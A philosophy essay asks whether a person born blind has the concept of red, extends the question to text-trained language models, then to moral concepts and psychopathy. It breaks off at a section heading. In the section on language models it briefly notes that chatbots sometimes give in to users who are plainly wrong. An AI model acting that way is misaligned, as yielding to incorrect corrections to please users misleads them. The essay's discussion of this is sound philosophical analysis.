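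Philosophers who disagree about whether someone born blind can have the concept of red mostly agree about what a concept is. *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (Verdejo, 2018) gives the standard account, on which concepts are the components of thoughts. Anyone who can think that blood is red has the concept of red, so the dispute is about what someone born blind is thinking when she talks about red. On the experience view, she must have seen red to have the concept. On the deference view, she only has to use the word as a member of a community that knows what it means. On the inference view, she has to draw the right conclusions from thoughts about red. On the two-concept view, she has one concept of red but lacks another.

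### The experience view

Few philosophers now accept Locke's claim that experience supplies all the materials of thought. But according to Umeå University's *Thought and experience*, even his critics often accept that people can acquire the concepts of simple qualities, such as red and pain, only through experience.

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) explains each concept by its possession condition, which is what a thinker must satisfy to have the concept. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, points out that part of the condition for red concerns what a thinker would believe about things she perceives. Roughly, when something appears in a part of her visual field that has a certain quality, and she takes the perceptual conditions to be normal, she must be disposed to believe, because of that quality, that it is red.

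Explaining "red" as "looks red" would be circular, because it uses the word "red". Smith's *Peacocke on red and red′* says that Peacocke avoids this circle with a property he calls red′ ("red prime"), which belongs to the visual experience rather than to the object seen. To have the concept of red, a child must have red′ experiences but doesn't need the concept of red′.

Ruth has never had an experience of this kind, so she doesn't meet the condition. Gilbert Harman reached a similar conclusion in 1990. He held that having a concept depends on how it functions in a person's thinking, and that the concept of red must arise naturally and immediately from seeing red things. He wrote that "the blind person lacks the full concept of something's being red". The word "full" leaves open that a blind person has part of the concept.

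It seems odd to deny that Ruth believes what she says about red and orange. Peacocke had an answer, which he developed for a sighted person who refuses to call a certain dark shade red. He distinguished the conditions for possessing a concept from the conditions for a report of someone's belief to be true. The latter concern words and who defers to whom, so "Ruth believes that red is closer to orange than to green" could be true even if she lacks the concept. Verdejo objects that a report of a belief describes the believer's state of mind, and that Peacocke never explains how she could have a belief containing a concept she doesn't possess. I think this objection is right only if "belief" means the same thing in both cases, which is part of what is in dispute. Verdejo notes that Peacocke's later work seems to allow people to possess concepts they only partly understand.

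The experience view predicts that if Ruth suddenly gained sight, she couldn't pick out the red things in a room without help. Marmor expected the same of her students. The view doesn't predict how well blind people answer questions in words, so their success in similarity tasks doesn't refute it.

Blind adults found "redder" more natural for comparing a red mug with a purple one than with a blue one, so they were using either the concept of red or a substitute that supports many of the same judgments. Experiments can show which judgments the substitute supports, but not whether it is a different concept or the same concept in a person who knows less about red.

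### The deference view

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and when his doctor explains this, the man accepts that he was wrong. He doesn't protest that his belief was true in his own sense of "arthritis". Burge concluded that the man had been thinking about arthritis all along, because he lets the practice of his community settle what the word applies to.

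Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of beliefs a person associates with the concept. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell beeches from elms, so his conception of each was limited, but he could still believe that there were elms in the park. Ball applies the same argument to colour. Some sighted people call certain orange things red and withdraw the claim when others object, and Ball thinks they also have the concept of red.

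Suppose Ruth guesses that strawberries are yellow and a friend tells her that they are red. If "red" and "yellow" stood for her own private concepts, she could reply that she and her friend were both right, but she would be far more likely to say that she had been wrong. On the deference view, her ignorance about strawberries doesn't count against her having the concept of red, and her readiness to accept the correction is a reason to think that she has it.

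Ball offers three arguments against the idea that sighted people have a concept of red that Ruth lacks:

1. If Ruth gained sight, she could truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." What she wondered about and what she now knows seem to be the same thing. Compare someone who knew Venus only as Hesperus, the evening star, and wondered whether Hesperus was bright. She can't later report that she used to wonder whether Phosphorus, the morning star, was bright.
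2. Ruth and her sighted friend seem to share beliefs, such as that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red. If the friend's concept is different, the two can share this belief only if the friend also has Ruth's concept. The friend would then have two sets of thoughts about red, and nobody notices having two sets.
3. On gaining sight, Ruth would acquire a huge number of new beliefs, including that what it's like to see red is not a number. It is hard to believe that she would be learning this.

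I think the first argument is the weakest, because people ordinarily speak loosely about who knew what under which description. The third is better, because anyone who thinks that seeing red gives Ruth a new concept has to explain why so few of the thoughts that concept makes possible would surprise her.

A defender of the experience view can weaken it by requiring experience only for full possession of the concept, not for deferential possession. Ball replies that partial understanding doesn't normally stop people from learning facts by being told. Burge's patient, for example, can learn from his doctor that arthritis is a disease of the joints. It would be strange if Ruth understood a sentence about seeing red, knew that the speaker was reliable, and still couldn't learn what the sentence conveys. Ball adds that a scientist with nobody to defer to could introduce the concept by stipulating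 that it stands for whatever it is like to be in a certain brain state. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, he rejects the philosopher Torin Alter's later attempt to revive the objection by appealing to mastery of a concept.

Ball agrees that a person who has never seen colour has an impoverished conception of red. This makes the deference view hard to test with the existing data, because the view is compatible with all the variation among blind people. It also explains none of that variation. On this view, the early-blind students whose judgements fitted Marmor's colour circle best and worst all have the concept of red, and Ruth would still have it if she had swapped orange and green.

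The view that blind people can have the concept of red predicts that they will treat sighted people's corrections about colour as corrections of fact, not of word use. Researchers could test this by correcting blind participants' wrong answers about the colours of animals and asking whether they had been mistaken. Marmor's students, who remembered advice on how to dress for a sighted public, seem likely to say yes. But that result would also fit the view that Ruth's words mean red although she lacks the full concept.

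### The inference view

Logical concepts are the clearest examples of concepts that consist in a role in reasoning. Peacocke held that a thinker has the concept of "and" if she finds three kinds of inference compelling: from p and q separately to "p and q", from "p and q" to p, and from "p and q" to q. She must find them compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else.

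A similar account of red might require a thinker to infer that scarlet things are red, that nothing red all over is also green all over, and that a red thing is closer in colour to an orange thing than to a green one. Ruth can make all three inferences. Her ignorance about strawberries shouldn't matter, because a sighted person who has never come across a strawberry can still have the concept of red. Verdejo makes a similar point about animals. Many people don't know that sponges are animals, but nobody concludes that only biologists have the concept of an animal.

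Ludwig classes Peacocke's theory as broadly a conceptual role account, and Harman also explained concepts by how they function. The experience view and the inference view can therefore start from the same theory, but they differ over whether the role of "red" must include the step from seeing a red thing to believing that it is red. Blind people can master much of the rest of the role.

Marmor found that blind participants vary in how much of this they master, and Ruth could make her remark knowing only which colours are warm and which are cool. On the inference view, then, either people can have the concept to different degrees, or some of the blind participants have it and others don't. Experiments can show which inferences a person makes, but not which ones she has to make to have the concept.

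Peacocke required a possession condition to settle what the concept applies to. The condition for "and" does this, because only one way of assigning truth and falsity to "p and q" makes all three steps valid. A second problem with colours, then, is that the similarities alone may fit several ways of matching names to colours, unless Ruth knows very precisely how similar the colours are.

Facts about objects can help settle which colour a person's word refers to. If Ruth knows that blood and stop signs are red, then her word "red" can hardly stand for the colour of grass. Her ignorance about strawberries now matters slightly, because she has one fewer fact tying the word to a colour. Someone who knew of no red things at all would have to rely on other speakers to settle which colour she was talking about. For people with large gaps in their knowledge, then, the inference view has to be combined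 with the deference view. Verdejo describes a general form of this difficulty. If a theory allows people to have concepts they only partly understand, it has to explain how their partial understanding picks out one concept and not another.

### The two-concept view

Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995) starts from Frank Jackson's Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision before she has seen any colour. It then introduces Marianna, who has also lived in a black-and-white house. One day the house fills with artificial objects in every colour, but nobody tells her what the colours are called. Experimenters show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide and ask which colour she thinks people see when they look at the sky. She has heard that the sky is beautiful, so she picks the red slide.

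Marianna still believes what people told her, that the sky appears blue, but she also expects it to look like the red slide. Nida-Rümelin calls the first belief nonphenomenal and the second phenomenal, and marks the difference with subscripts. In this notation, Marianna believes that the sky appears blue<sub>np</sub> and that it appears red<sub>p</sub>. Every colour word in a report of a belief needs its own subscript, because Marianna also believes that blue<sub>np</sub> things appear red<sub>p</sub> to people with normal sight.

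Marianna makes progress in two steps. Seeing the slides lets her ask which of these colours the sky has, and going outside on a sunny day gives her the answer. Nida-Rümelin (1998), in *On Belief About Experiences*, argues that philosophers should describe such cases in terms of phenomenal belief rather than the usual "knowing what it's like". One reason, also given in her earlier paper, is that a phenomenal belief can be false, as Marianna's is, whereas knowing what it's like has no obvious false counterpart.

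Nida-Rümelin explicitly declines to posit a separate concept of red for nonphenomenal belief. She thinks people with such beliefs share a way of acquiring them and a place in a community that speaks the language, but no special concept of red. Others do posit separate concepts. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, by David Chalmers, assumes from the start that concepts of what experiences are like can't be reduced to physical or functional concepts.

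On either version, Ruth has nonphenomenal beliefs about red and no phenomenal ones. If she gained sight, she could look at some unlabelled paint chips and wonder which was red, a question she can't ask now. A talking colour detector wouldn't help her ask it. Nida-Rümelin points out that a blind person could use such an instrument to identify the colours of things and still lack phenomenal beliefs about them. This suggests that being able to pick out red things is different from being able to think of red as it looks.

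Ball would object that we don't notice having two sets of thoughts about red. Nida-Rümelin can reply that in ordinary life, a sighted person who has one of the two beliefs nearly always has the other, so nobody needs to tell them apart. People have one without the other only in unusual cases such as Marianna's.

The proposal that sighted people's brains store colour knowledge in two forms only weakly supports this view, because brain scans can't show whether two stores of knowledge amount to two concepts.

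Nida-Rümelin's example of "pseudonormal" vision shows how testing could fall short. According to one hypothesis about inherited colour-blindness, some people have the light-sensitive pigments of the retina arranged unusually, so that red things look green to them and green things look red. They would still learn to call tomatoes red and would probably pass most naming and sorting tests, yet their phenomenal beliefs about how tomatoes look to other people would be wrong. A genetic test might identify them, but it wouldn't settle whether their concept of red is the same as everyone else's.

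I find this the most useful account of Ruth's situation, provided it is treated only as a distinction between kinds of belief. The deference view explains how she can have the beliefs she got from other people, and the idea of phenomenal belief describes what she would gain by seeing.

### The same question about a language model

Suppose a text-trained model produces the sentence "Red is closer to orange than to green" but gives the wrong colour for strawberries. (A real model would be more likely to get strawberries right and make mistakes about finer similarities.) Anyone who thinks that Ruth has the concept of red has some reason to think that the model has it too, because both learned the word from people's sentences and neither has seen red. Someone who grants the concept to Ruth but denies it to the model needs a reason other than the model's never having seen red.

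Something else may still disqualify the model. On the experience view, neither Ruth nor the model has the concept of red, but the reason depends on the version of the view. Peacocke required visual experiences of a certain kind, and connecting a camera to a model might not provide any. Harman required the right connection between perceptual input and the concept, which a camera might provide if the model's processing of the signal counts as seeing.

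The inference view is hard to apply to the model for a different reason. Text-only models separate warm colours from cool ones well, which is all that Ruth's remark requires. But producing the right sentence isn't the same as finding an inference compelling, and Ludwig notes that Peacocke explains what makes a step *primitively* compelling without explaining what it is to find a step compelling at all. What it is to find a step compelling is the main question for a model, though we can usually leave it vague when discussing people.

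### Whether a model defers or refers

The deference view seems the most promising for a model, because text connects it with many people who can see. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's training text traces back to the things people were writing about, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things. On this view, a model's word "red" can refer to red even though the model has never had contact with anything red.

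But referring to something is easier than having a concept of it. The sentence "Strawberries are red" in a cookery book refers to strawberries, though the book has no concepts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the view that language models are like libraries, passing on meanings that people have already put into words. They think the hardest case for this view is a model that invents a new name for a new thing, since there is no earlier use of the name to pass on. The word "red" doesn't raise that difficulty, because people have used it for centuries. So a model could use "red" correctly even if it only passes on meanings as a library does.

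Burge's argument requires more than that a person's words refer. The patient in his example has beliefs and revises them when a doctor corrects him. Ball's principle is that a thinker has a concept if she can exercise it in her thoughts, so it applies to a language model only if the model has thoughts. Applying the principle without first arguing that the model has thoughts assumes most of what is in question.

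A model can apologise when a user corrects it about strawberries. But the patient accepts his doctor's correction because the doctor knows more about arthritis, and he wouldn't accept it from a child. Chatbots sometimes give in to users who are plainly wrong, which looks more like agreeableness than deference. Researchers could test whether a model accepts corrections more readily from people in a position to know, and whether it then applies them to new questions. A correction in conversation also leaves the model's stored numbers unchanged, so it is usually lost when the conversation ends. That loss doesn't by itself rule out deference, since a person with severe amnesia can defer to a doctor and forget about it an hour later.

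In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Patrick Butlin argues that the answer depends on a system's tasks. On his view, a system that only predicts text has no tasks involving anything outside the text, so it doesn't represent the world. A chatbot whose tasks concern the world, such as booking flights, might represent it, and could then share people's concepts through the social route that Burge described. This would put many current systems in a better position than the bare text predictors of a few years ago, but whether a system had the concept of red would depend more on its tasks than on what it had learned about colour.

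### Missing one sense and missing all of them

Ruth also has other senses, which the model lacks. She can pick up a strawberry, smell it and ask a friend what colour it is. Her thought is about that particular strawberry because she is holding it. She also knows from hearing and touch what it is to perceive a quality in a thing, so she can understand colour as a similar quality perceived by sight.

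Ruth has senses other than sight, while the model has none. This difference matters less for colour than for most other things, because Ruth can't feel a strawberry's redness and, like the model, depends on what sighted people say about it. But the difference matters a great deal for whether the model has any concepts at all. Blind people can think without sight and deaf people without hearing, but they have other senses, so this doesn't show that a thinker could do without every sense.

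In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has no senses but can still think, for example about mathematics. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think or understand. A pure thinker seems plausible in the case of mathematics, because it is hard to see what the senses would contribute to the thought that seven is prime. It is less clear how a pure thinker would come to think about red. It might grasp a pattern of similarities among nine items without any idea that the items are qualities of things people see.

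*The Vector Grounding Problem*, a preprint by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière from the same year, argues that a model's internal states could be about things in the world even if the model has no connection with the senses. In their view, this depends on the model's causal links with the world and on its training, for instance whether people have corrected its answers for being false. There would be a stronger case that a model's internal states refer to colours if its trainers had marked down "strawberries are blue" than if it had only learned to continue sentences.

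Neither argument shows that any existing model thinks. Chalmers stipulates that his pure thinker thinks and, if he is right, shows that it doesn't need senses to do so. Nobody doubts that Ruth thinks, and the only question is which thoughts about red she can have. For a language model, it is an open question both whether it thinks and which thoughts about red it can have. Experiments on colour can help answer the second question only if there is some independent reason to believe that the model thinks.

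## The analogy from colour concepts to moral concepts

Some philosophers think that people call acts wrong because of how they feel about them, much as people call things red because of how they look. The moral counterpart of the formula for red is:

An act is wrong if and only if it would draw disapproval from suitable judges in suitable conditions.

The word "suitable" has the same role here as "normal" has in the colour formula. A man who sees a nurse hurt a child may disapprove only because he doesn't know she is giving a vaccination, so the conditions have to be suitable. Another man may disapprove of whatever his rival does, so the judges have to be suitable too.

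Suppose a woman called Nora has never felt guilt, indignation or disapproval, but she grew up among people who feel all three and talks about right and wrong as they do. If the formula is right, she is in much the same position with "wrong" as Ruth, the woman born blind, is with "red". So if Ruth can have the concept of red, perhaps Nora can have the concept of wrong.

One reason to accept the formula is that wrong acts have little in common besides our disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who lists lying, hoarding, polluting and insulting among other immoral acts and asks what else they share. A utilitarian would answer that they all reduce happiness. But reducing happiness may be what makes the acts wrong rather than what wrongness is, since people who deny that only happiness matters still seem to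 be talking about wrongness.

### Disapproval that people feel and disapproval that acts merit

The two main versions of the formula differ over whether "would draw disapproval" is a prediction about people or a claim about what the act deserves.

David Lewis gave a version of the first kind. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) each developed a dispositional theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. According to the summary of the reprint of Lewis's paper (Lewis, 1999), a value is whatever "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. This is a theory of value in general, so a theory of wrongness would have to be worked out from it. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, which means a good enough psychologist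 could discover what is valuable by finding out how people would respond under ideal conditions.

Such a theory seems to make values depend too much on what people happen to be like. If a drug permanently changed everyone's eyes so that grass looked red, it would not be absurd to say that grass had become red, but if a drug removed everyone's disapproval of cruelty, hardly anyone would say that cruelty had become acceptable. Lewis denied that his theory implies that different things would be values if we had different dispositions, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

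John McDowell's "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985) avoids this result. As Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes it, McDowell proposed that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit "merited responses in appropriate agents". David Wiggins defended a similar view in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987). According to Tappolet (1994), in *The Sense and Reference of Evaluative Terms*, Wiggins held that the meaning of an evaluative word involves a sentiment, although the word doesn't refer to the sentiment. On views like these, the formula becomes:

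An act is wrong if and only if it merits disapproval.

Many well-informed people in the ancient world did not disapprove of slavery. On the first version, slavery was wrong at the time only if those people were unsuitable judges or in unsuitable conditions, and its defenders have to explain which was true without assuming that slavery is wrong. On the second version, slavery merited disapproval whether or not anyone disapproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* draws the same contrast with jokes. On a simple dispositional view, a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions, but people also laugh at bad jokes.

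The word "merits" creates a difficulty for McDowell's reply to J. L. Mackie, who had argued that objective values would be very strange things, unlike anything else in the world. McDowell replied that colours are real although we can understand them only through how things look. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a tension between two readings of this reply. One reading makes values real but leaves Mackie's objection unanswered, while the other answers Mackie but puts the reality of values in doubt. The difficulty is roughly that facts about how things look to people aren't strange, but facts about what an act deserves look a lot like the kind that puzzled Mackie.

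Michael Smith's contribution to the 1989 symposium combines features of both versions. He holds that an act is right for a person just in case she would desire to do it if she deliberated in accordance with valid principles of reason. The words "would desire" make this a claim about her psychology, but the principles of reason play the role that merit plays for McDowell. Mark Johnston, the third contributor, also gave reason a central role, holding that something is a value if there is good reason to value it.

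### Smith's blind speaker

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith used the example of a blind person to argue about moral concepts. His argument is part of a dispute about the amoralist, an imaginary person who sincerely judges that some acts are wrong but does not care at all. David Brink argued that such a person is possible, and Philosophy, et cetera (2005) quotes his description of someone who regards certain demands as moral demands "and yet remains unmoved".

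Smith thought this was impossible except in people who are being irrational. R. M. Hare had already argued that when an amoralist says stealing is wrong, she uses "wrong" in inverted commas and means only that other people call it wrong. Brink objected that this fails to take the amoralist seriously, since she may have moral opinions that nobody around her shares.

Smith's example is a better answer than Hare's. Imagine a woman, blind from birth, who has always been connected to a machine that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She says "red" when she feels one sensation and "green" when she feels another. Her colour judgments are at least as reliable as a sighted person's, and the same properties of objects explain them, so she is not just reporting what sighted people say. Yet many philosophers deny that she has colour concepts, because they think this requires the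 ability to have the right visual experiences.

Smith did not need to settle whether they are right. The example shows that someone can use a word reliably, even for the same underlying reasons as everyone else, without having the concept. Brink's amoralist may likewise always apply "wrong" correctly and still fail to make a moral judgment. Smith thought that the two sides had reached a stalemate, and offered a separate argument to break it. When a good person changes her mind about which party she ought to vote for, her motivation changes too. Smith argued that someone who separates moral judgment from motivation can explain this only by saying that she has a general desire to do whatever is right. He called such a desire a fetish, because good people care directly about things like honesty or their children's welfare. Smith therefore used the blind speaker to defend his position against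 an objection, and relied on the separate argument to support it.

The experiments show that real blind people are almost the reverse of Smith's speaker. She can sort laundry by colour, but the example doesn't require her to know that purple is closer to red than blue is, or why stop signs are all the same colour. Blind people mostly can't sort things by colour without an instrument or a sighted helper, but many know at least roughly which colours are alike, and as a group they predict and explain the colours of objects much as sighted people do.

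This makes Smith's example less useful as a model of the amoralist. It is easy to deny that his speaker has the concept of red, perhaps partly because she does only what a colour detector does. The amoralist is supposed to do much more, such as give reasons for her verdicts, compare one wrong with another and apply her views to new cases. A closer parallel would be a well-informed blind adult who also owns a talking colour detector. Somebody who denied that she has the concept of red could no longer point to anything she gets wrong, and would have to say that she lacks the concept simply because she lacks the experience. None of the experiments can refute that, because Smith's opponents and supporters could agree about everything she can do.

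Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, describes a similar case about food. Scientists on another planet, who don't need to eat, investigate a chemical property out of curiosity. By coincidence, all and only the things that humans find delicious have it. Lenman says the scientists have not been investigating deliciousness, because they don't have that concept. That seems right, but these scientists have never heard of humans or eating. Nora, like Ruth, lives among people who have the responses she lacks, and she learned her words from them.

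### The argument in numbered steps

The argument from colour to morality can be set out as follows.

1. Some people born blind know how colours are related and can explain and predict the colours of objects, although they have never had a colour experience.
2. Anyone who knows this much about colour has the concept of red.
3. Disapproval matters to the concept of wrong only in the way that colour experience matters to the concept of red.
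4. So anyone who knows as much about wrongness has the concept of wrong, even if she has never felt disapproval.
5. A person can learn that much about wrongness without ever feeling disapproval.
6. So a person can have the concept of wrong without ever having felt disapproval.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so the argument depends on premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. The experiments bear directly only on premise 1. They support it for some blind adults, most of them well educated, but other blind adults in the same experiments knew much less.

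Whether premise 2 is true depends on the theory of concepts. The deference view supports it, the inference view supports it for people who know enough, and the experience view rules it out. On the two-concept view, a blind person has one way of thinking about red and lacks another. Similarly, Nora could presumably believe that theft is wrong but could not think of it the way an indignant person does.

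The argument depends on Premise 3 to get from colour concepts to moral concepts, and that premise is a large assumption. Sight is undisputedly a single sense with its own organ. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* discusses the idea that people can also see the rudeness of a gesture or the injustice of a deed, which some philosophers reject on the grounds that moral perception would be too different from ordinary perception. If they are right, Nora isn't missing anything very like a sense. Three more specific differences between the two cases together cast doubt on every premise except the first.

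### Agreed samples and disputed verdicts

People can use a paint chart to settle whether a colour is crimson, and almost any sighted person can tell Ruth whether her coat is red. Nora has no such chart for checking whether eating meat is wrong, and her friends may give her opposite answers. It is therefore unclear what she should learn, which is a problem for premise 5. The disagreement also blocks the easiest way of extending premise 2 to morality. If Ruth has the concept of red because she defers to the sighted, Nora needs someone to defer to, but people who feel disapproval don't agree about what is wrong.

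Disagreement is also a problem for the formula for wrongness. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) asks what a dispositional theorist should say if people's responses don't converge. If suitable judges in suitable conditions would still disagree about eating meat, then either there is no fact about whether it is wrong, or it is wrong for some people and not for others.

The best reply starts from the fact that people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. In a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, people on a distant twin of Earth use "good" as we do, to praise acts and decide what to do, but apply it according to different principles. When a visitor from Earth argues with them about whether an act is good, the two sides seem to disagree, not merely to use the same word for different things. *Good on Twin Earth (2014)* explains this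 by comparing moral terms with terms for natural kinds. People once thought that water was an element, and they were wrong about the same stuff that chemists now call H₂O. On this account, people's beliefs about morality don't settle what their moral words apply to, so people with very different beliefs can still talk about the same thing, and Nora could talk about it too.

One weakness of the comparison with water is that chemists eventually found what all samples of water have in common, while moral philosophers have not agreed on anything that plays the same part for wrong acts. But Nora doesn't need to wait for them, because there is about as much agreement that some acts are wrong, such as torturing a child for fun, as there is about any colour, and she can learn the arguments on each side of the disputed cases. Smith notes that when two people disagree about a moral question, each assumes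 that at least one of them is mistaken and asks for the other's reasons, whereas people who disagree about Turner and Pollock can put it down to taste. So a girl learning to use "wrong" hears far more reasons than a blind child hears about why one colour resembles another.

This reply saves premise 5 but changes what the premise requires. Ruth can usually accept what she is told about her coat, but Nora has to weigh what people tell her about morality, as everyone else does.

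### Judgments that guide action

Judging that a coat is red does not by itself make anyone want to do anything, but someone who judges that lying is wrong is normally at least a little reluctant to lie. If this reluctance is part of moral judgment, then premise 3 is false, because knowing all the facts and relations is not enough to have the concept of wrong, even if it is enough to have the concept of red.

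In the 1989 symposium, Smith presents the difficulty as three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgments express beliefs.
2. Making a moral judgment is necessarily connected with being motivated.
3. Motivation requires desire, and a desire is a different thing from a belief.

Emotivists give up the claim that moral judgments are beliefs, and McDowell gives up the claim that motivation requires a separate desire. Philippa Foot gave up the claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and compared morality with etiquette. A rule of etiquette may require people to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and someone who breaks it has done what she shouldn't, even if she doesn't care about the rule. Smith describes this as the difference between recognising a norm and embracing it. If Foot is right, Nora can recognise that lying is wrong without being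 motivated to avoid it.

Smith thought morality was different, because people deliberate about what is desirable in order to act. But Michael Stocker had pointed out that someone who is tired, ill or in despair may still see the good to be done and have no will to do it. Smith therefore claimed only that a person who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational.

Lenman uses another thought experiment to argue that moral judgment is connected to motivation. On a planet called Amorality, everybody can detect the moral facts, and university departments record them in the spirit of pure mathematics, but the facts don't affect anybody's behaviour. Lenman calls the story preposterous, and says it shouldn't be if moral judgment could exist without motivation. A single amoralist seems possible only because the people around her do care about morality, and her word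 "good" gets its meaning from them.

Lenman's argument is persuasive about a whole planet of amoralists. A planet where everybody had always been blind would also have no concept of red as we understand it, but on the deference view that does not show that Ruth lacks the concept. Lenman might answer that an amoralist who defers to others means only "what other people call wrong". But Ruth doesn't mean "what other people call red", since she can say that everyone in a shop was mistaken about a coat because of the coloured lighting, just as Nora can say that everyone in a village was mistaken about a widow because they had heard a false rumour. Lenman accepts that an amoralist may apply a society's code better than those who believe in it, as an atheist may interpret Scripture better than believers. Nora could go further and say that part of the code is mistaken.

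An easier reply is that motivation and feeling are different things. Kant described a man with no sympathy for others who helps them because he thinks it is his duty. Nora could similarly never feel indignant and still want to avoid doing what she judges wrong. Lenman counts as a desire any state that aims to make the world fit it, including a desire about one's own desires, so Nora's want would satisfy his requirement without any warmth or anger. Smith would call her motivation a fetish if all she wanted was to do whatever is right. That may be a criticism of her character, but it doesn't seem to show that she lacks the concept. Nora, as described, lacks only feeling, so an argument against the amoralist, who lacks motivation, doesn't automatically apply to her.

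Moral judgments may also differ in how they motivate people. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, doubts that they share any essential feature related to motivation. The title alludes to Peter Singer's argument that well-off people ought to give far more to the poor. In Sackris's example, student readers may accept an argument like Singer's and give nothing, though they keep their promises to friends. If some ordinary moral judgments don't motivate people, then Nora's lack of motivation isn't enough to show that she isn't making any.

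### Predicting disapproval and judging that it is merited

Someone who knows how a tomato would look to normal observers in normal conditions knows its colour, without having to ask whether it merits looking red. On McDowell's and Wiggins's version of the moral formula, knowing how people would respond is not enough, because the response must also be merited. Someone in a small town in 1850 could have predicted that the neighbours would disapprove of a woman who left a violent husband, and still not have known whether she had done anything wrong. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, argues against Smith that an agent's response to what seems morally desirable is not a response in the same sense as seeing a colour, because objects produce colour sensations in us, whereas responsible people appraise what is in front of them.

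This is the most serious of the three differences. It counts against premise 3, because an experience of red cannot be unjustified in the way that disapproval can. It also counts against premise 5. Much of what a blind person learns about colour from language is how things look to others, and the moral equivalent is only knowledge of what others condemn. That knowledge can't be all there is to everyone's concept of wrong. As Lenman points out, if everyone used "good" to mean "what others consider good", it would mean "what others consider to be what others consider good", and so on without end.

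The best reply is that people support judgments of merit with reasons, and that Nora can learn to follow reasons. Smith compares fighting for a city with fighting for justice. Asked why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, people defending it could simply say that they grew up there. Someone fighting for liberty and justice would try to show that these are worth caring about, for anyone who can ask the question. Smith then gives an example of how such a justification might run. Suppose it is a valid principle that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable to some degree, though other considerations may outweigh it. Then:

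1. Nora believes that a man is in pain and that she could relieve it by fetching his medicine.
2. From the principle, she concludes that fetching it is desirable.
3. If she sees the pain and refuses to draw this conclusion, or draws it and has no desire at all to fetch the medicine, she is failing to respond to reasons.

These steps resemble the way blind people predicted the colours of invented objects, by reasoning from a general principle to a new case. None of the steps refers to disapproval, guilt or sympathy.

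The weak point is the principle. Simon Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, called the hope of proving bad people unreasonable "the permanent chimaera, the holy grail of moral philosophy". Blackburn thought that the grip of moral considerations depends on desires that reason cannot supply. If so, Nora can follow the steps but has no reason of her own to accept the starting point. Smith has since changed part of his answer. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he says that *The Moral Problem* was wrong about what makes a person's basic desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better account in the nature of agency.

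Followers of Wiggins would press the objection differently. They think people refine their sense of what merits disapproval partly by feeling it and comparing their feelings, so they can't work out what merits disapproval first and learn to feel it afterwards. A woman who had never been amused could learn that good jokes are surprising and that long explanations spoil them, and she might predict quite well which jokes people would dislike. It is less clear that she could tell whether a new joke deserved a laugh. On this view, Nora would have a partial grasp of wrongness, good enough for familiar cases but unreliable for new ones. Researchers could test this prediction on people with psychopathy, for example, or on language models.

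### The view that moral concepts never depended on feeling

Some philosophers would reject premise 3 and say that the concept of wrong is not tied to a feeling. For Kant, moral requirements are requirements of reason. On a simple version of this view, to think that an act is wrong is to think that there is a decisive reason not to do it, and someone can think that calmly. Wrongness would then be more like being prime than like being red, because a person can understand that seven is prime without feeling anything about it.

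*Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* offers some support for this view. It argues that when people talk about reasons for action, they ordinarily assume that the reasons exist independently of anyone's responses. If so, the formula for wrongness can't be an analysis of what people mean by "wrong", and philosophers who accept the formula are proposing that we change our concept. The example of the drug that removes everyone's disapproval of cruelty also supports this view, since most people would say that cruelty was still wrong.

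Lenman's challenge to moral realists also applies here. They have to explain what believing that an act is wrong amounts to, if it needn't involve any feeling or desire. They could answer that it is believing there is a decisive reason not to do it, but critics will ask what a decisive reason is, and whether someone indifferent to every such reason could really think there were any. These questions revive the dispute about motivation, but not the claim that believing an act is wrong requires feeling disapproval.

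If moral concepts do not depend on feeling, the argument from colour fails at premise 3, but its conclusion is still true. Nora would have the concept of wrong for the same reasons as anyone else, and experiments on people born blind would be irrelevant to her case. A flaw in the comparison with colour therefore does not show that Nora lacks the concept. Showing that would require a separate argument that nobody can understand wrongness without having felt disapproval.

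## Moral verdicts from people with psychopathy and from language models

Nora, who has never felt guilt, indignation or disapproval, is imaginary. The real people most like her have psychopathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes psychopathy as a set of traits that includes charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt.

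The parallel with blindness is weak in several ways. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and researchers disagree about how much feeling is missing. It is defined partly by a lack of guilt and empathy but not by a lack of anger, so someone with psychopathy might still feel indignant when cheated. Dishonesty is one of the traits, so answers about morality may be insincere, whereas blind people have no reason to give false answers about colour. Most studies also test students or members of the public who score fairly high on a questionnaire, not people with a diagnosis.

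### Telling moral rules from conventions

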